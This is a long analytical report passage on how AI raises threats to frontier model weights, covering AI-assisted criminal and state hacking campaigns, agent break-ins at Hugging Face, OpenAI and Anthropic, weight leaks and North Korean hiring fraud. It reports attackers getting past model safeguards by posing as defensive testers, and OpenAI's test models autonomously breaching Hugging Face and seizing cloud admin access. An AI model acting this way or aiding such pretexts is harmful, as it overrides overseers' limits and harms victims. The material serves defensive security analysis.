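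The head start was longer if we measure it to when attackers could use a model like this without interference. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that its public models block most cyber work, while approved security teams can apply for three levels of access with fewer blocks. Todd reports that in a test of multi-stage attacks, the public version refused at the first prompt every time. The version for general defensive work blocked 46 of 50 attempts, and the one for professional attack testing blocked none and completed 34, as many as a model with no safeguards.

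These results show that the blocks affect what a user can do, but a test with set tasks is weak evidence of how well they would stop a criminal who keeps rephrasing requests. In May, Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. Vetted access also gives criminals something new to steal, since anyone with a security firm's login might be able to use the less restricted version until someone noticed.

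The partners used their lead well, as Mozilla's fixes show. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, so even a five-week lead was long enough to fix a flaw that someone had checked and reported promptly. It was far too short to clear the whole backlog. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and thousands more still needed checking.

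## Criminal and state campaigns that used AI

Real campaigns show what attackers have managed to do with AI, not just what models can do in tests and bug hunts. Since 2025, AI has helped some unskilled attackers carry out more advanced attacks than they could before, and it has multiplied how much already skilled groups can do. But the unskilled attackers seem to have hit mostly weakly defended victims.

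### Attackers with little skill

In 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month. According to Jackson and colleagues, the agent scanned thousands of VPN endpoints (the systems that let staff log in from outside), broke into networks, and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. But Anthropic, which investigated the case, found that the criminal had given the agent a file of preferred hacking techniques, so they probably weren't a complete beginner.

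*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* gives a better view of a novice at work. OALABS, a malware research group, analysed more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server that an attacker had taken over and used as a base. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and broke into at least 14 companies. Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, quotes OALABS's finding that the attacker often supplied "only vague, low-skill prompts". Claude did the rest, including researching exposed services, writing exploits, collecting the data and ranking the victims by how much ransom they might pay. The attacker also revealed his name and location by carelessly editing a CV on the same server.

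The agents wrote exploits for published flaws, so the 14 companies had probably left unpatched systems open to the internet. An attacker who scans for such systems finds the worst-defended companies first. AI gave this attacker a new ability, because he apparently couldn't have written the exploits himself, but SL1 already covers this kind of attack.

Other novices have had less success. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examines AI logs that hackers accidentally left exposed, and concludes that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI adds. One person who understood little programming got a working tool for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs, but couldn't fix the tool without the model, which began to refuse. A junior security tester had an agent try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, and none worked.

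A more capable operator used AI to turn a published web flaw, React2Shell, into an automated system for stealing logins. The operator's target list had 9,180 machines, and the stolen files came from 54 targets. If all 54 were on the list, the success rate was about 0.6 percent, which is far too low for someone who wants to break into one particular company.

The skilled attackers in the same study got much more out of AI. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, which could research a victim, break in and keep access without human help. They succeeded several times, mostly in Southeast Asia.

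### A lone hacktivist and a criminal gang

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains the strongest evidence that one person can now do a team's work. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) used Claude to attack European political parties, news media, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including donor records and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. Anthropic thinks a campaign like this would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

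The hacktivist also used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites. The exploit created a false administrator account on the sites of at least four victims. This case supports raising lone professionals' score of 2 for individual zero-days. But it is unclear how much the hacktivist could have done without Claude, and a political party's website is a much easier target than a network that holds model weights.

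AI mostly helped suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that had long stolen data and demanded payment, do more of the same kind of work. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for logins that developers had left in the code. In one attack, a single stolen developer token led to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

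The gang also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, so the size of frontier weights alone won't stop a gang if the company holding them doesn't limit outgoing traffic.

Google's findings show how quickly attackers' use of AI changed. The February 2026 report in Google Threat Intelligence Group's series on AI misuse, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, described attackers' "productivity gains" in late 2025. By September 2026, according to CyberInsider, Google had found a criminal who used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours.

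In November, Google reported an attack system that could turn a new patch into a working attack without a human. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the system, exploit_agent, compares a web application's code before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google's analysts stressed that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", so AI is multiplying attacks of an existing kind.

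Attackers don't have to build such systems themselves. On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source tool for AI-driven security testing, since at least August. The targets included organisations in finance, government, technology and defence. The FBI doesn't sell AI, which makes its warning useful evidence that the tools are spreading.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

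In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's operators chose the targets and told Claude they were doing defensive testing for security firms. Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen logins and sorted the stolen data.

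Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

People still did 10 to 20 percent of the work overall, so one person might not be able to run a campaign of this size. If people must supply that share of the hours, the lone professional in the earlier example, who had 120 hours to spend, could support a campaign of 600 to 1,200 hours. The ten-person gang in that example had 4,800 hours. People also had to check Claude's false claims, such as logins that didn't work, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

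Only "a handful" of the intrusions succeeded, and SC Media puts the success rate at roughly 10 to 17 percent. The hacktivist's higher rate of 33 percent doesn't mean the hacktivist was the better attacker, because political parties are usually easier to break into than large technology companies and the hacktivist probably had newer models.

AI mainly saved the Chinese group labour. A well-resourced state could already carry out such intrusions with human hackers, and the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source hacking tools. The campaign matters for weaker attackers because others could copy its method. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the method used in every class of attacker it investigated.

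Outsiders criticized the 2025 report. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers doubts about the 90% figure, which is hard to check because only Anthropic has the full logs. SC Media noted that Anthropic hadn't explained how it identified the group, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Other critics said the report gave defenders little they could use.

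LeCun's accusation concerns Anthropic's motives and doesn't show that any finding is wrong. The complaints about missing evidence are stronger. Anthropic partly answered them in its 2026 report, which lists internet addresses and other traces that defenders can look for in their own records.

### State-linked groups in 2026

A Russian espionage group used AI to make its malware harder to detect. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking operation, and found more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and, if one recognised it, changed and rebuilt the malware until it passed. Spies already rewrote malware after defenders caught it, but AI speeds up the cycle, which makes each new detection rule less useful.

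This seems to conflict with Irregular's finding that models were barely improving at evasion. The difference may be that a security product gives immediate feedback, while a suspicious analyst doesn't. According to Markovic, Google found that the attack tools it saw in November "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

Some outside evidence also supports the account of the Russian case. The group tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to send malware to guests, a technique Microsoft had described in July 2026.

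North Korean hackers have used AI to get hired under false identities and to study known flaws in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw North Korea's APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and check exploits. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI.

A Chinese-speaking group is harder to place in RAND's classes. Anthropic calls the group's work espionage, but two members were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The group targeted about 50 organisations. It also ran agents around the clock to search for flaws in security software and in network appliances, the devices that control traffic into and out of a company. The agents took apart the software, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on lab copies. One of these searches produced more than a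 dozen possible zero-days in a month.

If this was a small group without state support, the rate at which it found possible zero-days is the best evidence from a real campaign that OC3's score of 2 for zero-days in bulk is now too low. But the group may have had state support, since its agents also collected military and political information in line with state priorities. It had also confirmed only some of the possible zero-days. Its hands-on intrusions, all against victims in China, began with automated exploits in some cases and with weak or stolen logins in others.

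### Zero-days in attacks

By late 2026, AI had played a part in several attacks that used or were meant to use zero-days:

| Date | Attacker | Flaw | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Lone hacktivist | WordPress installation process | False administrator accounts on at least four sites |
| May 2026 (reported) | Criminal groups working together | Login check in a system administration tool | Google may have stopped a planned mass attack |
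| October 2026 (reported) | Not named | Two flaws in Zammad, a help-desk program | An agent took full control and stole data |
| November 2026 (reported) | Suspected China-linked hackers | MONAI Label, a medical-imaging program | Full control of a university server |

The May case involved the first zero-day exploit that Google Threat Intelligence Group believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google inferred AI's role from the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that AI helped write the exploit, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw. The case doesn't show that a weaker class of attacker has caught up, because the attackers were already prominent criminals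 and RAND gave gangs a 4 for individual zero-days.

The Zammad victim was DIVD, a Dutch organisation that helps others fix security flaws. Paganini (2026) reports in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* that the agent then moved on to other services. Someone had probably prepared the exploit beforehand, because seconds is very little time to discover two flaws. The speed shows how little time defenders had, but it is weak evidence of how skilled the attacker was.

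*Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) credits the agents with finding the flaw in the November case. State hackers could already find zero-days, but agents may make more software worth searching. Human experts would rarely spend weeks on a specialised program like MONAI Label, whereas an agent can search it cheaply. AI companies also use a lot of specialised software, some of it maintained by small teams.

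Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may explain part of the increase, but the count doesn't separate AI-assisted exploits from the rest. Markovic notes that defenders also have to deal with many AI-written exploits that don't work.

### Attacks that run on someone else's AI

Attackers often don't pay for the AI they use. The OALABS attacker used a copy of a software developer's Claude set-up. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service. A ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks. Stolen access also hides the attacker, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

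Stolen keys weaken one of the limits on amateurs. The earlier cost estimates assumed an OC1 attacker could spend at most $1,000 on AI. An attacker with a stolen key can use much more AI than that would buy, until the owner or the provider notices.

Some attackers have tried to automate this theft. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that the security company Symantec studied in summer 2026. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the agent's operators sent it their full instructions. These directed the hijacked model to scan for targets, exploit web software, steal databases and logins, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. The agent had about 74 tools and could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

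The decoy didn't carry out the instructions, so Symantec's evidence shows what the operators wanted but not whether the agent could have done it. The planned attacks were ordinary, but the plan to have a victim's model direct them, at the victim's expense, was new.

### Which campaigns become public

AI providers see misuse only on their own services, as Anthropic acknowledges about its 2025 investigation. Attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no logs with any provider. Providers also see an attacker's prompts more clearly than the effects on victims. For example, Anthropic reports that ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control electric-car chargers in people's homes, but that claim could be a boast or a model's mistake.

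The public record is biased towards careless attackers. The Talos and OALABS logs, for example, exist only because attackers left them where others could find them. Suppose 100 skilled and 100 unskilled attackers use AI, and investigators catch 2 of the skilled ones and 20 of the unskilled ones. The public record would then contain ten times as many unskilled attackers as skilled ones. It could therefore make AI look mainly like a tool for novices while missing most of what it does for experts.

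Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones it found. A novice who breaks into 14 companies is more likely to be written up than 50 novices who break into none. This selection may explain why Anthropic says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, while Talos, whose collection includes failures, found that skill still matters a great deal. AI and security companies also have commercial reasons to make the threat look serious, and AI companies have a reason to emphasise that they stopped it.

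No threat report has a comparison group, so investigators have to guess what the attacker would have achieved without AI. That is easier when logs show someone asking for basic help, as some of the Talos logs do, than when the attacker may already have been skilled, as with the hacktivist.

The published cases may also understate what the newest models can do for attackers. All the cyber cases in Anthropic's 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic credits the stronger models' safeguards, but it may also have missed some attackers.

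## AI-agent break-ins at AI companies

Most victims of the AI-assisted campaigns that investigators have described were easier targets than a frontier AI company. But between July and October 2026, people using AI agents, or agents working alone, broke into systems at Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one case, three people using an Anthropic model got into OpenAI's systems in less than three days. There is no public evidence that any of these intruders copied a frontier model's weights.

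### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, told Anthropic that it had used AI agents to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders test its systems and report flaws. Four former staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting department, had founded the startup only months before the break-in.

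The two companies' accounts come mainly from a Washington Post story about Cathedral's draft report. The fullest summary is *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

| | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Under 12 hours | Days of failed attacks on Anthropic's own software came first |
| What the agents reached | Meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about advanced models | Limited parts of the sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records |
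| Conduct | Kept access to data to the minimum | Broke some of the programme's rules and didn't disclose all its activity |
| Importance | Weak business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |

The two accounts differ more about what the break-in means than about what happened. Anthropic said the agents never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Chowdhary (2026) points out in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that nobody has independently verified either account. Anthropic's statement about the weights is still easy to believe, because Cathedral sells security and would have had a strong reason to announce it if its agents had reached them.

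Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* notes that if Anthropic is right about the failed attempts, the 12 hours cover only the successful part of the search. Even with the failures included, the effort took days, less time than RAND allows a lone professional. The failures also suggest that Anthropic's own software was harder to break into than its suppliers', at least for these agents.

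An Anthropic representative said that the company's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us", and that Anthropic shut off access the same day. The monitoring may have missed other activity. The statement also doesn't give the time between the first entry and the first alert, which would matter most in a theft. Cathedral planned to report what it found, so it had less reason to hide than a thief would.

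Anthropic then disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. The company has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Neither side has named the suppliers, so outsiders can't tell how many other AI companies use the same products.

Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's report at the Washington Post's request and thought the researchers had found significant problems. Stamos believed that every company has trouble with outside applications that connect to its systems, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. An Anthropic employee who resigned in September had already criticised the company for relying on conventional commercial software.

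An unnamed Trump administration official concluded that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, China might not be far behind. But China's best hacking groups already rank well above a startup in RAND's classes, so the break-in is little evidence of what they can do. It is better evidence of what criminals can do, though Cathedral was better established than "a bunch of kids" suggests. Tangermann reports that it had raised $160 million and was working for at least three federal agencies.

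### Hacktron and OpenAI

A smaller team, from the Indian security firm Hacktron, had got into OpenAI in July. Hacktron wrote that on 25 July it combined two critical vulnerabilities to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts (quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI*, 2026). One flaw was in a forum and the other was in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets one login open several services. Jungco reports in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (2026) that the researchers used Claude Opus 5 and reached internal systems in under 72 hours.

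CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that there were three researchers. Like Cathedral, they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026).

Access to an employee's ChatGPT account would not by itself give a thief access to a server that holds weights, but it could help, since the account may contain code, internal plans or anything else the employee has pasted into it. A flaw in single sign-on is more worrying than a flaw in one application because the same login may give access to many applications.

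### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The agents were OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI was testing. They also read credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. In addition, they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud.

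Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts the company's security alerts to separate real signs of trouble from routine noise (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The system flagged the break-in when it linked several alerts, none of which had revealed the agents on its own.

By then the agents had spread into several internal clusters (groups of connected servers) over a weekend. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July. The 13th was a Monday, and on Thursday the 16th Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". So the agents probably had around four days before anyone responded. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend slowed its response.

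The agents took about 17,600 actions, or two to three a minute around the clock. Most failed, and each failure gave the defenders a chance to notice them. The agents still lasted for days at a company with a working detection system, so stealth may matter less than sceptics of AI hacking assume, at least when defenders respond slowly. Frontier developers may respond faster, as Anthropic apparently did, but the two cases are too different to compare directly.

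Hugging Face is also an imperfect stand-in for a frontier developer. Much of what it holds is already public, and its service requires it to accept files from strangers. A company that keeps its best model secret can store the weights on systems that never handle such files.

### How the attackers compare with RAND's classes

The break-ins had very different starting points, so the amount of progress each attacker made isn't directly comparable.

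| Break-in | Starting point | People and time | Furthest known point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron into OpenAI | Outside | Three researchers, under 72 hours | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and some internal systems |
| Cathedral into Anthropic | Outside | A small security company, several days | Parts of the sales, personnel and IT systems |
| OpenAI's models into Hugging Face | Outside | No person directing the attack, about four days | Full control of at least one production server |
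| OpenAI's models within OpenAI | Already on the company's machines | No person directing the attack | Administrator access to part of the cloud |

Hacktron's resources were closest to OC2, RAND's class for a lone professional. If three people each worked ten hours a day for three days, they put in 90 hours, compared with the 120 hours assumed earlier for an OC2 attacker, though three specialists know more than one generalist. Cathedral is harder to classify, but its operation was probably somewhere between OC2 and OC3, because it took a small team only a few days. RAND classes operations by the resources they use, so Cathedral's $160 million doesn't put it in a higher class, even though that is far more than the $10 million an OC4 operation can spend.

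The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit any class of attacker well. It used no human hackers, which seems to put it below even an amateur's attack, but Axios reports that its main driver was an internal research model that OpenAI hadn't released, and an amateur could not have bought access to that. The attack is best read as a preview of what weaker attackers could do once models that good are available without safeguards.

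The models inside OpenAI started from an insider's position, so they didn't need to get past the login page, and their activity could look like normal work.

Cathedral and Hacktron had permission, which made their work easier, as it does for other bug hunters. As security firms, they may also have qualified for less restricted AI models. But bug-hunting programmes usually forbid tricking or bribing employees, and researchers are expected to stop once they have proved a flaw. A criminal could have used data stolen from the first system to break into the next.

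Like the threat reports, these cases have no comparison group. Skilled people were breaking into large companies through bug-hunting programmes long before AI agents existed, and many other researchers may have tried their agents on the same companies and failed.

The closest thing to a comparison with human attackers comes from the Hugging Face attack. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the models did in hours what would typically take a person a couple of weeks, according to The Star's *OpenAI models pulled off hack in hours that usually takes weeks* (2026). The whole attack lasted days, so "hours" presumably refers to the main part of it. If the estimate is right, it suggests that AI sped up an attack skilled people could already carry out, rather than making a new kind of attack possible. RAND gives an OC2 attacker several weeks, so a skilled enough professional already had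 time for an attack like this one. AI would change which class of attacker could do this only if someone without that skill could get the same result. That is plausible because the models had no skilled operator guiding them, but no novice has been shown to do it at an AI company.

The flaws in Cathedral's case were probably zero-days, because Anthropic waited for its suppliers to fix them before turning the software back on. A small team getting through in days fits the view that RAND's OC2 score for individual zero-days is now too low. But it is debatable whether reading sales records and Slack messages is enough progress towards the weights to count as a success on RAND's scale.

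### From business systems to weights

A company can keep a break-in like Cathedral's away from its weights in three main ways.

One defense is to divide the network into segments. The sales software and the training servers, for example, sit in separate segments with few connections between them, and each connection requires authentication. An intruder in the sales software then has to find a person, machine or password with access to both segments. Segmentation fails when the same credentials open several segments. At Hugging Face, the agents collected credentials after their first break-in and then moved into several clusters. IT systems are a particular risk because they often manage everyone's accounts and laptops. Anthropic says that Cathedral reached only a limited part of its IT systems, but the risk depends heavily on which part.

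Companies can also limit how many people have access to the weights. If 40 of a company's 4,000 employees can read them, an attacker who takes over ten accounts at random has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one of the 40 (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The chance is higher if the attacker knows which accounts to target. Personnel records, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models could all help identify the 40, so the data that Cathedral reached could be useful to a weight thief even though it contains no weights.

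The third barrier is a limit on outgoing data, and the Hugging Face case suggests that it might have to slow a theft for four days. In that time, a connection of 100 megabits per second could send out about 4.3 terabytes, while one capped at one megabit per second could send only 43 gigabytes. Private code repositories and credentials are usually small enough to copy out under such a cap, so the agents' success in copying them is weak evidence that they could have taken frontier weights.

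The break-ins did not properly test these barriers, so they don't show whether the barriers would have stopped the researchers. Cathedral had no permission to steal weights and stopped at business systems, and Hacktron reported the flaws it found instead of going further.

### Known thefts and leaks of weights

Both leaks that RAND lists came from people who already had legitimate copies. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted a download link on a public forum. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers put a compressed version of a Mistral model online. Both leaks are closer to RAND's insider cases than to hacking, and they show that a developer who shares its weights depends on every recipient to keep them secure.

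The hacker in the best-known break-in at a frontier developer before 2026 also did not get the weights. In early 2023, the hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and stole details about the design of its technologies. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that no training data, algorithms or customer data appear to have leaked. Cathedral's agents reached the same kind of material three years later. An attacker could therefore already read an AI company's internal messages without the AI agents of 2026, though Cathedral may have got there faster.

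The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted no confirmed thefts of frontier weights, and none has become public in the year since, up to early December 2026. In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The employee has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

This clean record is evidence against very frequent thefts, but it can't rule out a serious risk. If five frontier companies each had a 10 percent chance of losing their weights in any given year, there would still be about a 21 percent chance that none of them lost any in three years (0.9¹⁵). If the yearly chance were 20 percent, that figure would be less than 4 percent. The record also covers only a few months of the most capable agents.

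The calculation also assumes that thefts become public. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 break-in that April, but the public learned of it only from press reports in 2024. A company whose weights were stolen would have even stronger reasons to stay quiet, and a competent thief would copy the weights without the company noticing.

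## Fake identities and deepfakes in hiring

Instead of breaking in, an attacker can get someone hired at an AI company, a method RAND calls candidate placement. The attacker trains a person, helps them become a strong candidate for a sensitive job, and then uses the access it gives them. One of RAND's examples is Marcus Klingberg, who passed information to the Soviet Union while deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute. The method is costly, but a state can use the same trained agents against many organisations, since many look for similar candidates. RAND scored it above 1 only for the two classes of state attacker.

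RAND puts insiders in OC3 because of their access, whatever their skill, so an amateur who gets an accomplice hired could reach OC3 without learning anything about hacking. This would be most dangerous for a company at SL2, because that level's threat model leaves out insiders. The danger also depends on the job. RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the research team, but a new remote contractor usually has much less access.

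Most of the evidence on AI's role concerns North Koreans who take remote IT jobs abroad under false identities. Conant and Tilley (2025), who work for the login company Okta, explain in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* that since at least 2020 the North Korean government has sent thousands of people to neighbouring countries to find such jobs. The schemes are older than today's chatbots, so AI has improved a method that already worked.

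### How a fraudulent hire works

AI helps with most stages of a fraudulent hire, but some of them still need people.

| Stage | What AI contributes | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Edited photos for documents and profiles | A real person's details, stolen or bought |
| Application | CVs written to match each advert, and help with correspondence | References that survive a check |
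| Interview | Suggested answers, a disguised voice, possibly a false face | Someone to appear on camera |
| Delivery of equipment | Almost nothing | Someone at a believable address to receive the laptop |
| Doing the job | Code, emails and translations | Someone to attend meetings and manage the work |
| Using the access | Help with searching files and finding flaws | Permissions that lead to something valuable |

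Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, named after one of the North Korean groups, describes workers using AI to replace the photos in stolen identity documents. If the new photo shows the worker's own face, it will match the person the interviewer sees, and the worker doesn't need a live deepfake.

Some workers probably use live deepfakes. Fortune (2025) quotes the security company CrowdStrike as saying that members of one group "very likely use real-time deepfake technology" in video interviews. This could let one person interview for the same job several times with different faces. CrowdStrike had seen workers searching for face-swapping apps and paying for deepfake services. That is good evidence that they wanted the technology, but weaker evidence of how often it worked.

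AI also helps one person manage many job applications. Okta found workers using AI services to handle emails and phone calls for several false personas, according to The Record's *North Korean IT workers seen using AI tools to scam firms*.

Delivering equipment is the hardest stage to automate. Employers usually post a laptop to the new hire, and a worker abroad needs someone in the right country to receive it. North Korean workers rely on "laptop farms", homes where an accomplice keeps the employers' computers running so that the workers can control them from abroad. A criminal who lives in the right country could receive the laptop without an accomplice, but would be much easier to arrest.

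Jackson and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that North Koreans with minimal coding ability were using AI to keep engineering jobs at Fortune 500 companies. This is the clearest sign in these schemes that AI lets weak attackers do things they otherwise couldn't. Other evidence fits the multiplying hypothesis better. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft called AI a "force multiplier" for North Korean groups, which were using it to speed up and expand the scheme.

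In an article collected by the AI Incident Database, an expert from the security company DTEX said that some North Korean workers were "doing a better job than most". People still share the work, and several may do the job of one supposed employee, so good performance can't be attributed entirely to AI.

### What the schemes have earned and stolen

The UN estimates that the workers earn $250 million to $600 million a year in fraudulent salaries, according to Fortune (2026). A UN sanctions committee said in January 2026 that North Korea's schemes, which also include stealing cryptocurrency, had affected 40 countries.

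American prosecutors have mostly caught the accomplices who ran laptop farms or supplied identities. The table draws on the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* and *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*, the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*, and CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

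| Accomplices | Companies affected | Money involved |
|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million earned |
| Chapman, the Arizona woman | 309 | $17 million scheme |
| Oleksandr Didenko | 40 | More than $1.4 million forfeited |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, in separate schemes | Almost 70 | $1.2 million earned |

The two largest schemes brought in only about $50,000 per company. That is low for software work, so many of the jobs probably lasted months rather than years. Someone trying to steal model weights might need longer than that to earn enough trust to get access to them.

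The six American accomplices took serious risks for less than $700,000 between them. Two of them, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, were sentenced to nine years and almost eight years in prison. Eight other defendants in the case were still at large in April 2026. A state can keep its workers out of reach of the victim's police, which AI can't do for a lone criminal.

Some workers have also stolen data. In early 2024, a member of the Wangs' scheme gained access to files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The stolen data included export-controlled technical information. The Justice Department also says that North Korean IT workers have taken proprietary data from other American companies and used stolen data for extortion.

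These thefts show that someone hired under a fake identity can steal valuable files from a company. Model weights would be harder to steal because they are far larger and, at a careful company, fewer people have access to them.

### The odds of getting into one particular company

*People, Process, Personas*, by Nisos, a company that investigates hiring fraud, describes one North Korean cell in unusual detail. Between December 2024 and September 2025, the cell's 22 workers sent at least 166,893 applications, attended more than 21,645 interviews and received at least 76 job offers. That is about one offer per 2,200 applications or 285 interviews. Each worker averaged roughly five interviews per working day, so CV generators and AI coaching probably helped a great deal.

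The cell could keep going through thousands of failed applications because it wanted wages, and almost any employer would do. Someone trying to steal frontier weights has only a few possible employers. Each of the cell's 22 workers ran up to four personas, for a total of at most 88. Suppose all 88 had applied for five jobs each at the same company, with the cell's average odds of 1 in 2,196 per application. If the applications were independent, the chance of at least one offer would have been about 18 percent (1 − (1 − 1/2,196)⁴⁴⁰).

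That is just under the 20 percent at which RAND's score would rise from 1 to 2. It is also generous to the attacker, because a company would probably notice 440 similar applications, and because an offer counts as success on RAND's scale only if the job helps the attacker get closer to the weights. On the other hand, a gang that prepared one strong candidate for one job might do much better than a cell sending applications in bulk.

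The two weakest classes of attacker have too little time for most such attempts. Amateurs have several days and lone professionals have several weeks, which is barely enough to get through a normal hiring process, let alone gain trust. A criminal gang has several months, and its candidate would earn a salary while waiting. RAND's score of 1 therefore still looks right for amateurs and lone professionals, but is less certain for gangs.

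### Attempts on AI companies

North Korean workers apply for AI jobs. Conant and Tilley traced more than 130 false or suspect identities to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies up to mid-2025. They found a marked increase in interviews at AI companies from mid-2023. But they count businesses that merely add AI to existing products as AI companies, and they think the workers were probably taking advantage of a hiring boom rather than singling out AI companies.

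Conant and Tilley report that at most 10 percent of the candidates in their sample reached a second interview, although they were less confident about what happened after the first. They warn employers not to be reassured by this, because one successful hire can be enough and software developers often get access to sensitive systems on their first day.

A fake IT worker from North Korea got a job on an AI team at KnowBe4, an American company that trains other companies' staff in security. Korea Daily's *U.S. cybersecurity firm detects a fake IT worker from North Korea* reports that the company held four video interviews in 2024, ran background checks and verified the candidate's references. It then sent the worker a laptop, which began loading malware as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4 discovered and fired the worker, according to Axios' *North Korean workers infiltrate cyber industry* (2024).

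If a security company's checks can fail like this, an AI company's could too. But neither KnowBe4 nor the defence contractor that lost files is a frontier developer. These cases show that candidates with fake identities can get AI-related jobs, but not that they can get jobs with access to frontier weights.

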